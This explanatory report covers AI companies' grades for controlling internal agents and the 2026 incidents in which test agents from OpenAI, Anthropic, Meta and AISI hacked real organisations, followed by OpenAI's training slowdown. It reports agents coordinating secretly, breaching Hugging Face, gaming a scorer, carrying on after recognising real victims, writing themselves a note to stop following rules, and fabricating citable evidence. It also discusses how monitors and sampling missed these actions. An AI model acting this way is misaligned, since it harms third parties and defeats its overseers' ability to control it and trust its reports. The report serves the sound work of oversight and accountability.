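*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. A containment plan wouldn't necessarily have prevented these incidents, but they show why companies need one, because a model can get past the first layer of protection even at a company with good scores for monitoring and gating.

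Anthropic could improve its grade more easily than any of the other four companies. A 3 for containment would raise its average to 3.00, a B on the usual American scale. If Anthropic already has a decent containment plan, it would only need to describe that plan publicly.

### OpenAI

OpenAI reached the same total with a 3 for containment and 12 points for the other five practices combined, compared with Anthropic's 15 for those five.

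The 3 is a big change from the year before. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public control plan at OpenAI. The company's Preparedness Framework, its document on managing the risks of its most capable models, required safeguards against misaligned models only if OpenAI had rated a model's cybersecurity risk as "High" and was using the model internally on a large scale. The framework suggested possible safeguards but didn't commit OpenAI to any particular one. Since OpenAI does the rating itself, it had some control over when the requirement would apply.

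By August 2026, OpenAI had a record of pausing its own AI workloads. This is better evidence than a promise, because a company loses time and computing power when it pauses, and one that has paused before is more likely to do it again. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI has a complete containment plan. Managers can pause work during a crisis without any protocol, and they may decide differently next time if a product launch is a week away, so a plan is most useful when they are reluctant to follow it.

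Some of OpenAI's commitments were also very new. On 18 August, the last day covered by Guidelight's evidence, it published its promise of stronger containment at every stage of training, so nobody outside the company had had time to see whether it would keep that promise.

OpenAI did comparatively well on containment, even though its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. Hiscott and colleagues report that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. A company with a good containment plan can still have an incident, and the plan helps only if somebody notices it. The break-in is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, and about how well it sealed off its test environment, than about its ability to shut a model down once it knows there is a problem.

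### How much should containment count?

Anthropic and OpenAI tie only because Guidelight gave the six practices equal weight. If containment counts double, each company's total is divided by seven instead of six. Anthropic scored zero on containment, so its total stays at 15 and its average falls to 15 / 7 = 2.14. OpenAI scored 3, so its total rises to 18 and its average to 18 / 7 = 2.57. If containment is left out, Anthropic averages 15 / 5 = 3.00 and OpenAI averages 12 / 5 = 2.40.

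| Weight of the containment plan | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 (B) | 2.40 (C+) |
| Same as the other practices | 2.50 (C+) | 2.50 (C+) |
| Double | 2.14 (C) | 2.57 (C+) |

The letter grades in the table are based on the assumption that Guidelight uses the usual grade-point scale. OpenAI gets a C+ in all three cases, while Anthropic's grade ranges from a B to a C. The two companies tie when all practices are weighted equally. Giving containment even slightly more weight than the average practice puts OpenAI first, and giving it slightly less puts Anthropic first.

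Both views are defensible. A company relies on containment when its other controls have failed, and if it has to improvise then, it may lose hours it can't spare. On the other hand, a company with good gates and monitors should need its containment plan less often. A missing plan is also easier to fix than a missing monitor, because a company can write a plan in a few weeks but may need much longer to build and test a good monitor.

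Any arithmetic average also lets a company make up for a 0 in one practice with high scores in others. The United Nations had this problem with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, and in 2010 it switched to a geometric mean. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a very low score lowers the result much more. Applied to Guidelight's scores, it would give Anthropic an overall score of 0, the same as Meta's. That is too harsh on a company with five 3s, though a plain average is probably a little too generous to one with no public containment plan.

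The choice of weights matters much less for the rest of the ranking. Doubling the weight of any single practice would leave Google in third place, behind both leaders and ahead of xAI and Meta. No set of weights could raise any company's overall score above 3, because no company scored higher than that on any practice.

### Google

Google scored nine points, an average of 1.5, which is below Guidelight's "limited" level. This may surprise people who know how much Google publishes about AI safety, including an AI Control Roadmap that sets out its plans for controlling advanced AI systems.

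Plans get little credit on a scale that measures implementation. If a company plans to restrict firewall changes next year, its agents can still change the firewall now. A roadmap is useful because it shows that the company has thought about the problem and lets outsiders check later whether it did what it planned. To get more credit, Google would need to say which parts of its plan are already working, and on which of its systems.

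Google finished six points behind OpenAI in Guidelight's study. But the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, the same grade for information sharing as OpenAI, a B−, so general secrecy doesn't explain Google's score very well. Either Google is unusually quiet specifically about its internal agents, or it has put fewer controls in place.

Google may also have protections that it doesn't think of as AI controls. Its engineers have long needed a colleague's approval to change the company's shared code. If the same rule applies to code that an agent writes, Google already has a check on one important kind of action, and perhaps nobody there saw a need to describe it in a document about AI. Google's size could also be a factor, because introducing a control across so many products and teams takes longer, and it is hard to write an honest public statement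 about a control that only half the teams have adopted.

These explanations could account for a few missing points, but they are less convincing for a six-point gap, especially because Guidelight invited the companies to disclose more.

### xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta each reached "limited" implementation or better on at most two of the six practices. xAI scored 0 on at least one practice, and Meta on at least two.

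Guidelight did not find convincing public evidence at xAI for most of what it looked for. An outsider would have to guess at most of the steps xAI would take in the firewall incident. Guidelight's founders had already written a report about xAI for SpaceX's investors, which is a possible source of bias, but it would take a large bias to explain a score this low. Even if the scorers were a full point too harsh on every practice, correcting for that would raise xAI's average to only 1.83, well below Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute, which has no connection to that report, gave xAI a D for information sharing and an F for governance and accountability.

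In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for a public plan for controlling Meta's AI systems and for evidence of safeguards in use, and found neither. Guidelight gave Meta four points a year later, which suggests that Meta had disclosed a little more by then, but the comparison is rough because the two organisations used different standards.

Meta does better on broader assessments. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's safety framework a C− in its summer 2026 index, only slightly below Google's C. Safety frameworks mostly deal with whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a company can have a respectable one and still say almost nothing about the agents it already uses internally.

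Meta could improve on its F without matching the leaders. If it reached "limited" implementation on all six practices, it would score 12 points and get a C, putting it ahead of Google.

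## What had gone wrong at the companies that summer?

Guidelight graded the companies on what they had published, but incidents disclosed in the weeks before its cut-off date also showed what had happened when some companies needed their controls. Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A British government body also disclosed that agents it was testing had targeted real people and organisations.

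All of these were tests of hacking skill. The tester gives a model a practice target to break into, and switches off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the most the model can do. This is reasonable if the test environment is sealed, but otherwise the model could try to break into real systems on the internet.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before the public heard about it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

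On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents got back on the internet through another previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment relied on.

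From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Decoder reports that they took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

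On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the break-in nine days after it started and seven days after it ended. This was about eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access in May, although some employees had already seen part of the problem. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days earlier.

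The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, reached some internal data and passwords, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used four accounts on other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Agents with this much access could have done far more damage, but their task didn't require it.

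OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, reached a different conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, and spent most of their remaining effort on getting the automatic scorer to accept them. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

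OpenAI gave a public presentation on the incident on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards had worked. Almost everything the public knows about why OpenAI's controls failed therefore comes from OpenAI.

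### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. When staff found signs that models had reached the internet, they stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

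The models were working in test environments run by Irregular, an outside contractor. After a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environments had internet access, even though Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that there was none.

In the most serious incident, a model collected passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

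The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in its written reasoning and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers three models in three different situations, and Anthropic warns against reading much into it. The research model's attack was the only one that ended because a person or model recognised that the victim was real, and Anthropic's staff didn't interrupt any of the three.

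Anthropic had resumed its tests by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had added new protections, including a monitor that can block an action and end the task. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In August, it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

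### The British tests and Meta

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its disclosure on 4 August. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents' misbehaviour started on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs.

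Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. One agent's use of the internet could make later agents more likely to use it too.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, the agent with the fake identities tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

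Meta disclosed its incident a day later and gave the least detail. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that the cause was a configuration error by Irregular, which said it was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Meta had told the model to attack a fictional company, but the model attacked a real one whose website used the same name. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

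Huo (2026), who covered Meta's statement for NPR, called it "very brief and vague". The public record doesn't show when the attack happened, how long it lasted, who noticed it or how serious the changes were.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's overview of the summer's disclosures doesn't mention Google or xAI. Their models may never have done anything similar, but the public can't tell whether either company has gone back through its records, as Anthropic did before it had anything to disclose.

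### Which of the six practices failed?

AISI is a government tester that Guidelight didn't grade, so Guidelight's practices apply to it only by analogy. The table shows how each practice fared in the four sets of incidents.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Present, but read too late | Present, but read too late | Present | Not public |
| Measuring monitors | Best monitors not running on these tests | Real-time monitors on only some tests | No monitor built for the test | Not public |
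| Gating | Missing | Missing | Missing | Not public |
| Circuit-breaking | Ineffective | Nothing triggered it | Worked within an hour of the alert | Not public |
| Containment plan | Present, but used late | Irrelevant | Mostly irrelevant | Probably irrelevant |
| Third-party review | Afterwards, excluding safeguards | Planned afterwards | Planned afterwards | Not public |

Logging worked better than the other safeguards. Anthropic needed detailed records to find six bad runs among 141,006, and OpenAI needed them to reconstruct two months of activity. But the records didn't help the victims, because nobody read the important parts in time.

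Anthropic has said that it generally checked only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. It hasn't said how large the sample was. If six of a company's runs are bad and it checks a random 1% of all its runs, it has about a 6% chance of seeing even one of the bad ones. If it checks 10%, the chance is slightly less than half. To catch something this rare, it needs to check nearly every run, which in practice means using an automated monitor.

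OpenAI had such monitors and was already using them on a large majority of the coding agents its staff worked with, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. When it later ran them on records of the incident, they flagged the relevant activity. A company in that position could measure its monitors honestly, publish an excellent result and still miss an incident like this one. Guidelight's practice of measuring efficacy therefore only helps if the company also says which agents the monitors cover. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI had measured the efficacy of its monitors before the incident.

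Gating was missing for a more understandable reason. The testers had removed safeguards that would have blocked harmful actions, because those safeguards would also have hidden what the models could do. But they could have gated contact with outside systems and still let the models attack practice targets. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the environment, and there was no other safeguard in place when that set-up was wrong.

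The most avoidable failure was probably OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the run continue after its tool had raised an alert and its staff had correctly traced the alert to the agents. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later had been in place and had covered this alert, staff would have had to stop the run two weeks before the break-in. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI had any fixed threshold for stopping a run at the time.

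OpenAI did better once it understood what was happening. It began stopping the test runs at once and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible, but then found another copy still in use on 29 July. Nine days is a long time to find every copy of a model that has attacked another company. Still, OpenAI carried out a real and expensive shutdown, which fits the "substantial" score that Guidelight gave it for containment. Concerns raised by the incident also contributed to OpenAI's later decision to slow model development.

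Anthropic's 0 for containment has little to do with its incidents. A containment plan is for a model caught trying to defeat its controls, and Anthropic found no attempt to escape. Its weakness that summer was in monitoring and gating, for which Guidelight gave it 3s. Those scores could still be right if they mainly reflect how Anthropic handles the agents its staff use for everyday work. Anthropic said its security push that spring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside contractors.

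OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's fuller explanation both appeared after 18 August, so Guidelight couldn't have used either in its scores.

Guidelight's six practices also don't include checking that a task can be solved, although apparently unsolvable tasks contributed to the incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. AISI found that an error in its instructions had made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model couldn't reach its practice target. A persistent agent with no legitimate way to finish its task seems especially likely to try an illegitimate one, so checking that a task can be solved is a simple precaution.

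### Had the agents "gone rogue"?

Much of the press coverage made the incidents sound like a revolt. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) used the phrase "gone rogue" in its headline to describe Meta's agents. Nolan (2026) wrote that Claude models had broken out of their test environment, although Anthropic said the route to the internet was already open.

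Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected to this language. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes him as saying that it makes control "much harder than it already is". Seth said that in Anthropic's case, the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. Ahmed adds that such language is convenient for AI companies, because people put less of the blame on a model's builders when it seems to act on its own. Blame can also shift easily between companies, as Meta's disclosure shows. Meta pointed to Irregular's configuration error, and Irregular pointed out that the problem was already known. Anthropic, to its credit, said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

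The security critics quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer mostly agree with Seth that the failures were human. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, said the incidents showed how little care had gone into designing and securing the tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed companies for moving too fast to do things well.

Seth's description suits the Meta and Anthropic cases better than OpenAI's. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised in their reasoning that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, and that most continued anyway. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Only a handful of about 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. In one of Anthropic's incidents, too, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real.

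"Rebellion" is a poor description too, because the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given. The outside investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some refused to take part in the attack. A better name for this sort of conduct is "genie behavior", which the security writer Bruce Schneier uses in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). It suggests a wish granted in a way the person making it never intended.

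Which description is right doesn't matter much for judging the companies' controls, because accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet is a control failure even if the model inside follows every instruction.

OpenAI's experience in July is the best evidence that ordinary security work won't be enough to fix the problem, as it should be if these were ordinary security mistakes. Its staff found a compromised system, repaired it as a competent security team would, and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out within about a day. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

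Other experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that companies should run such tests on computers with no connection to outside networks. This would probably have protected the outside victims in all four sets of incidents. Isolating the agents that write a company's code and run its experiments would be much harder, because they need access to its systems.

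## What did OpenAI say about slowing model development?

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in a statement published under the company's name that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The delay to its Astra model, reported eleven days earlier, was a separate decision.

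### What slowed down

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models "intended for deployment". In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks by trial and error and earns a reward for succeeding. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and monitor more of what its models were doing. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

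As worded, the two-week pause covered only models "intended for deployment", which left out research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI never meant to release that model and had already quarantined it. The new monitoring rules do cover such models, because they apply to all reinforcement learning with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

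Press reports tended to run together four things that OpenAI did that summer:

| Kind of slowdown | What OpenAI did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Slower training | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest run for longer | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Restricted internal use | Paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | Work resumed as it met the requirements |
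| Halted tests | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, right after the break-in | Runs resumed case by case, some only after changes |
| Delayed release | Held Astra back while it strengthened safeguards | Astra came out on 3 September |

The 18 August statement, in which OpenAI also described the halted tests and said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, was mainly about slower training.

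OpenAI had announced the restriction on internal use on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of cybersecurity risk. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI therefore paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

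That post doesn't mention a delayed release, although The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI had used it to announce one, out of concern that hackers could exploit the model. OpenAI did confirm on 1 September that it had delayed parts of both Astra's development and its release. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans.

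The Astra delay and the training slowdown were different decisions that affected some of the same work. The two-week pause included some training for Astra, but OpenAI later said that the larger runs it held back were for future versions. The model that customers got on 3 September did not depend on those runs.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing model development, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and wrote that its standards "must stay ahead of those risks". It told reporters in a briefing that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) mentioned only the first reason, saying that the hack had "stopped OpenAI cold".

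OpenAI began slowing its research before it reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, which suggests that the hack mattered more at first. It had stopped some research runs immediately after the break-in, and at the Black Hat conference on 5 August, Michael Dalton of its technical staff said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI had less choice about continuing with Astra. In its Preparedness Framework, the company had committed to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical threshold until it had adequate safeguards. Such a commitment is useful because managers make it before they know what they would give up by pausing. But they make it to themselves and can change it, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework that same month.

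### What the review found

OpenAI investigated the incident with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and gave its Safety and Security Committee oversight of the review. The review covered why the models had misbehaved, which safeguards had been missing and how staff had handled the early warnings.

One finding helps explain why OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in particular. In results published on 26 August, OpenAI reported that complicated forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. The training had then reinforced this behaviour. A company that restarts such a run with better firewalls but the same rewards may produce another model that behaves the same way, and would then depend on the firewalls to contain it.

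OpenAI responded by expanding its use of automated graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. The graders also reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken. OpenAI was also writing clearer rules for staff on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This is close to what Guidelight wanted under circuit-breaking.

The new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Its 30-minute rule for pausing starts only after that alert, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That would have been a big improvement in July, but a group of fast agents can still do a lot in an hour.

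OpenAI says monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Unless a company buys more chips, the monitored work has to fit into 1 / 1.2 = 83% of the chips it used before, a lasting slowdown of about 17%. This may eventually take more research time from OpenAI than the two-week pause did.

### The restart and Astra's release

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had restarted its large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It didn't say when the hold on the large run began. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

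OpenAI now rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, but judged the safeguards sufficient and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Several of OpenAI's own test results had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July incident, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

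These results are encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledged that "evaluation awareness", where a model may behave differently because it recognises a test, limits them. This is especially worrying for a test based on an incident that was in the news for weeks. The coding simulation is probably more informative than the perfect score because it used ordinary work and still revealed some misbehaviour.

Astra may also be harder to monitor than earlier models. On release day, Fortune (2026) reported that it used a more efficient design in which part of the model's reasoning is not in natural language, so people can't read it directly. Three days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he gave other reasons, including that models are getting better at manipulating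 their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

OpenAI had therefore spent August extending a form of monitoring that was becoming less reliable, so a monitor's success on records from July is weak evidence of how well it will work on Astra or its successors. The work still has some value, because the detectors that read a model's internal activity don't depend on its written reasoning being honest.

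Despite the slowdown, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The day before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

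### Six more episodes

By the end of September, OpenAI had also published a report on six episodes of misbehaviour by its models. Hunter (2026) describes two of the episodes in *AI Guardrails Are the New Black*. One research model wrote itself a note to stop following the rules. Another uploaded files to the internet so that it could later cite them as evidence.

The second episode is like a student writing a fake encyclopedia entry and then citing it. Anyone who checked the citation would find a real page that supported the claim, so a grader would need to know who created the page and when. The note is worrying because if a model can leave instructions for itself, a bad decision in one session may carry over to the next, and a monitor that checks each session separately could miss the connection.

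Publishing such episodes is a step towards openness, especially as OpenAI had no formal policy on reporting serious incidents in early September. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios at the time that the lack of one was "the big issue". But the count of six is little evidence of how often models misbehave, because a company that searches hard could easily report more episodes than a more careless rival that barely looks. Readers also need to know how many runs the company searched and how.

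### How people took it

Some of the approval came from past critics of OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He thought the effort was legitimate and that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, including the head of safety systems.

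Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler was more reserved, calling the changes "a good first step" but saying he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable rather than "ad hoc". He also said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing", which fits Guidelight's finding that companies were better at monitoring than at prevention.

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, thought the decision made ordinary business sense, because a company that sells unreliable products won't last long. On this view, outsiders don't have to trust OpenAI's motives, since customers will punish it for agents that go wrong. That argument works better for public products than for internal research, where agents can harm companies that aren't buying them, as happened when they attacked Hugging Face.

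iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) reports that Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Sceptics could argue that a company running late has an obvious reason to call the delay caution. But it also has more to lose from stopping, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning rather than the stage where it said it was behind. The admission therefore doesn't settle much about why OpenAI paused.

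Others thought the slowdown was far too small. In the days before the statement, activists protested outside one of OpenAI's offices to demand that executives commit to slowing down. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

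On 14 August, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause without believing it has to. Still, people who read only the first would have had the wrong idea of what Anthropic was doing that summer.

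### Can a company slow down alone?

The usual argument against one company slowing down alone is that its rivals will carry on. The careful company would lose customers, staff and influence, and a less careful one would release equally dangerous models anyway. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It warned that a pause by one developer while others moved ahead "could result in a world that is less safe". In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries, saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

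Pachocki says the best argument he sees for training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. If he is right, a careful company that stops training them also delays the tools that would protect everyone else. But he warns against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness, and it supports building defences more clearly than developing every capability quickly.

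An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon wrote that he would probably press a "magic button" for a global slowdown if one existed. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, disagreed that companies are unable to slow down. He replied that each lab already has "a unilateral slowdown button that slows down all the other labs", as quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. The writer Scott Alexander agreed with Irving in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, objecting to the word "magic" for something companies could do by normal means.

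The disagreement is about why the rivals are racing. If a rival would go at full speed whatever OpenAI did, OpenAI would only lose its place by pausing, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival is racing mainly because it fears OpenAI will get there first, a visible pause would remove some of that fear and let both slow down. Irving's description of the lab leaders supports both readings. He says they agree that the risks are enormous, but also that they are very competitive and each thinks it is safest if they get there first.

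OpenAI and Anthropic paused at around the same time in August. Roon wondered whether this was a success for the open letter on pacing AI development, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed. But each company had just discovered that its own models had hacked outsiders, so Anthropic might have paused even if OpenAI hadn't.

The case against slowing down alone is strong only for long pauses. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about a sixth of its lead in a two-week pause, but a six-month pause would leave it three months behind. OpenAI's experience fits this, since it held its largest run for weeks and still released a major new model on 3 September. Nobody has tested what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year.

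Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he also wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. However, The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's existing framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Altman worries that agreements between companies could look like collusion, a risk that a company avoids by acting alone.

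### How an outsider could tell

OpenAI hadn't published a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was or whether the safety work caused much of it. GPT-5.6 came out in early July and Astra followed about eight weeks later, a gap so short that many customers probably never noticed a slowdown. The most useful evidence would be a schedule of major training runs that a company had given to an independent body before anything went wrong.

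The body would also need records of what the company's chips were doing. Total electricity use wouldn't be enough, because a company can stop one large run and use the same chips for twenty smaller ones. OpenAI did continue with smaller runs, sensibly, to test its models and safeguards. The body would have to see what each run was training and how much computing power it used to find out whether those runs replaced the paused one.

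Knowing the conditions for restarting would help even more. OpenAI wrote that it restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but in its posts it didn't name a test result that would have kept the run on hold. If a company names that result beforehand and an outsider checks it, a restart shows that the safeguards met a standard. Otherwise, the managers may simply have been unwilling to wait longer.

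OpenAI's account is more credible for being specific. The company named the kind of training, the length of the pause and the date of the restart, any of which an employee could contradict. Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, also acknowledged that things were "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. The pause was probably real, but it's harder to judge whether it was long enough, because OpenAI set the standard, decided when it had met it, and had a new model to sell.

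## Do other outside reviews agree?

Three other outside reviews support Guidelight's general finding that the leading AI companies have incomplete safeguards. They relied on different evidence: private access to the companies' models, the judgement of an expert panel, and the text of the companies' safety policies. They agree less about individual companies, and one ranks Meta and xAI in the opposite order.

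### METR's access to internal models

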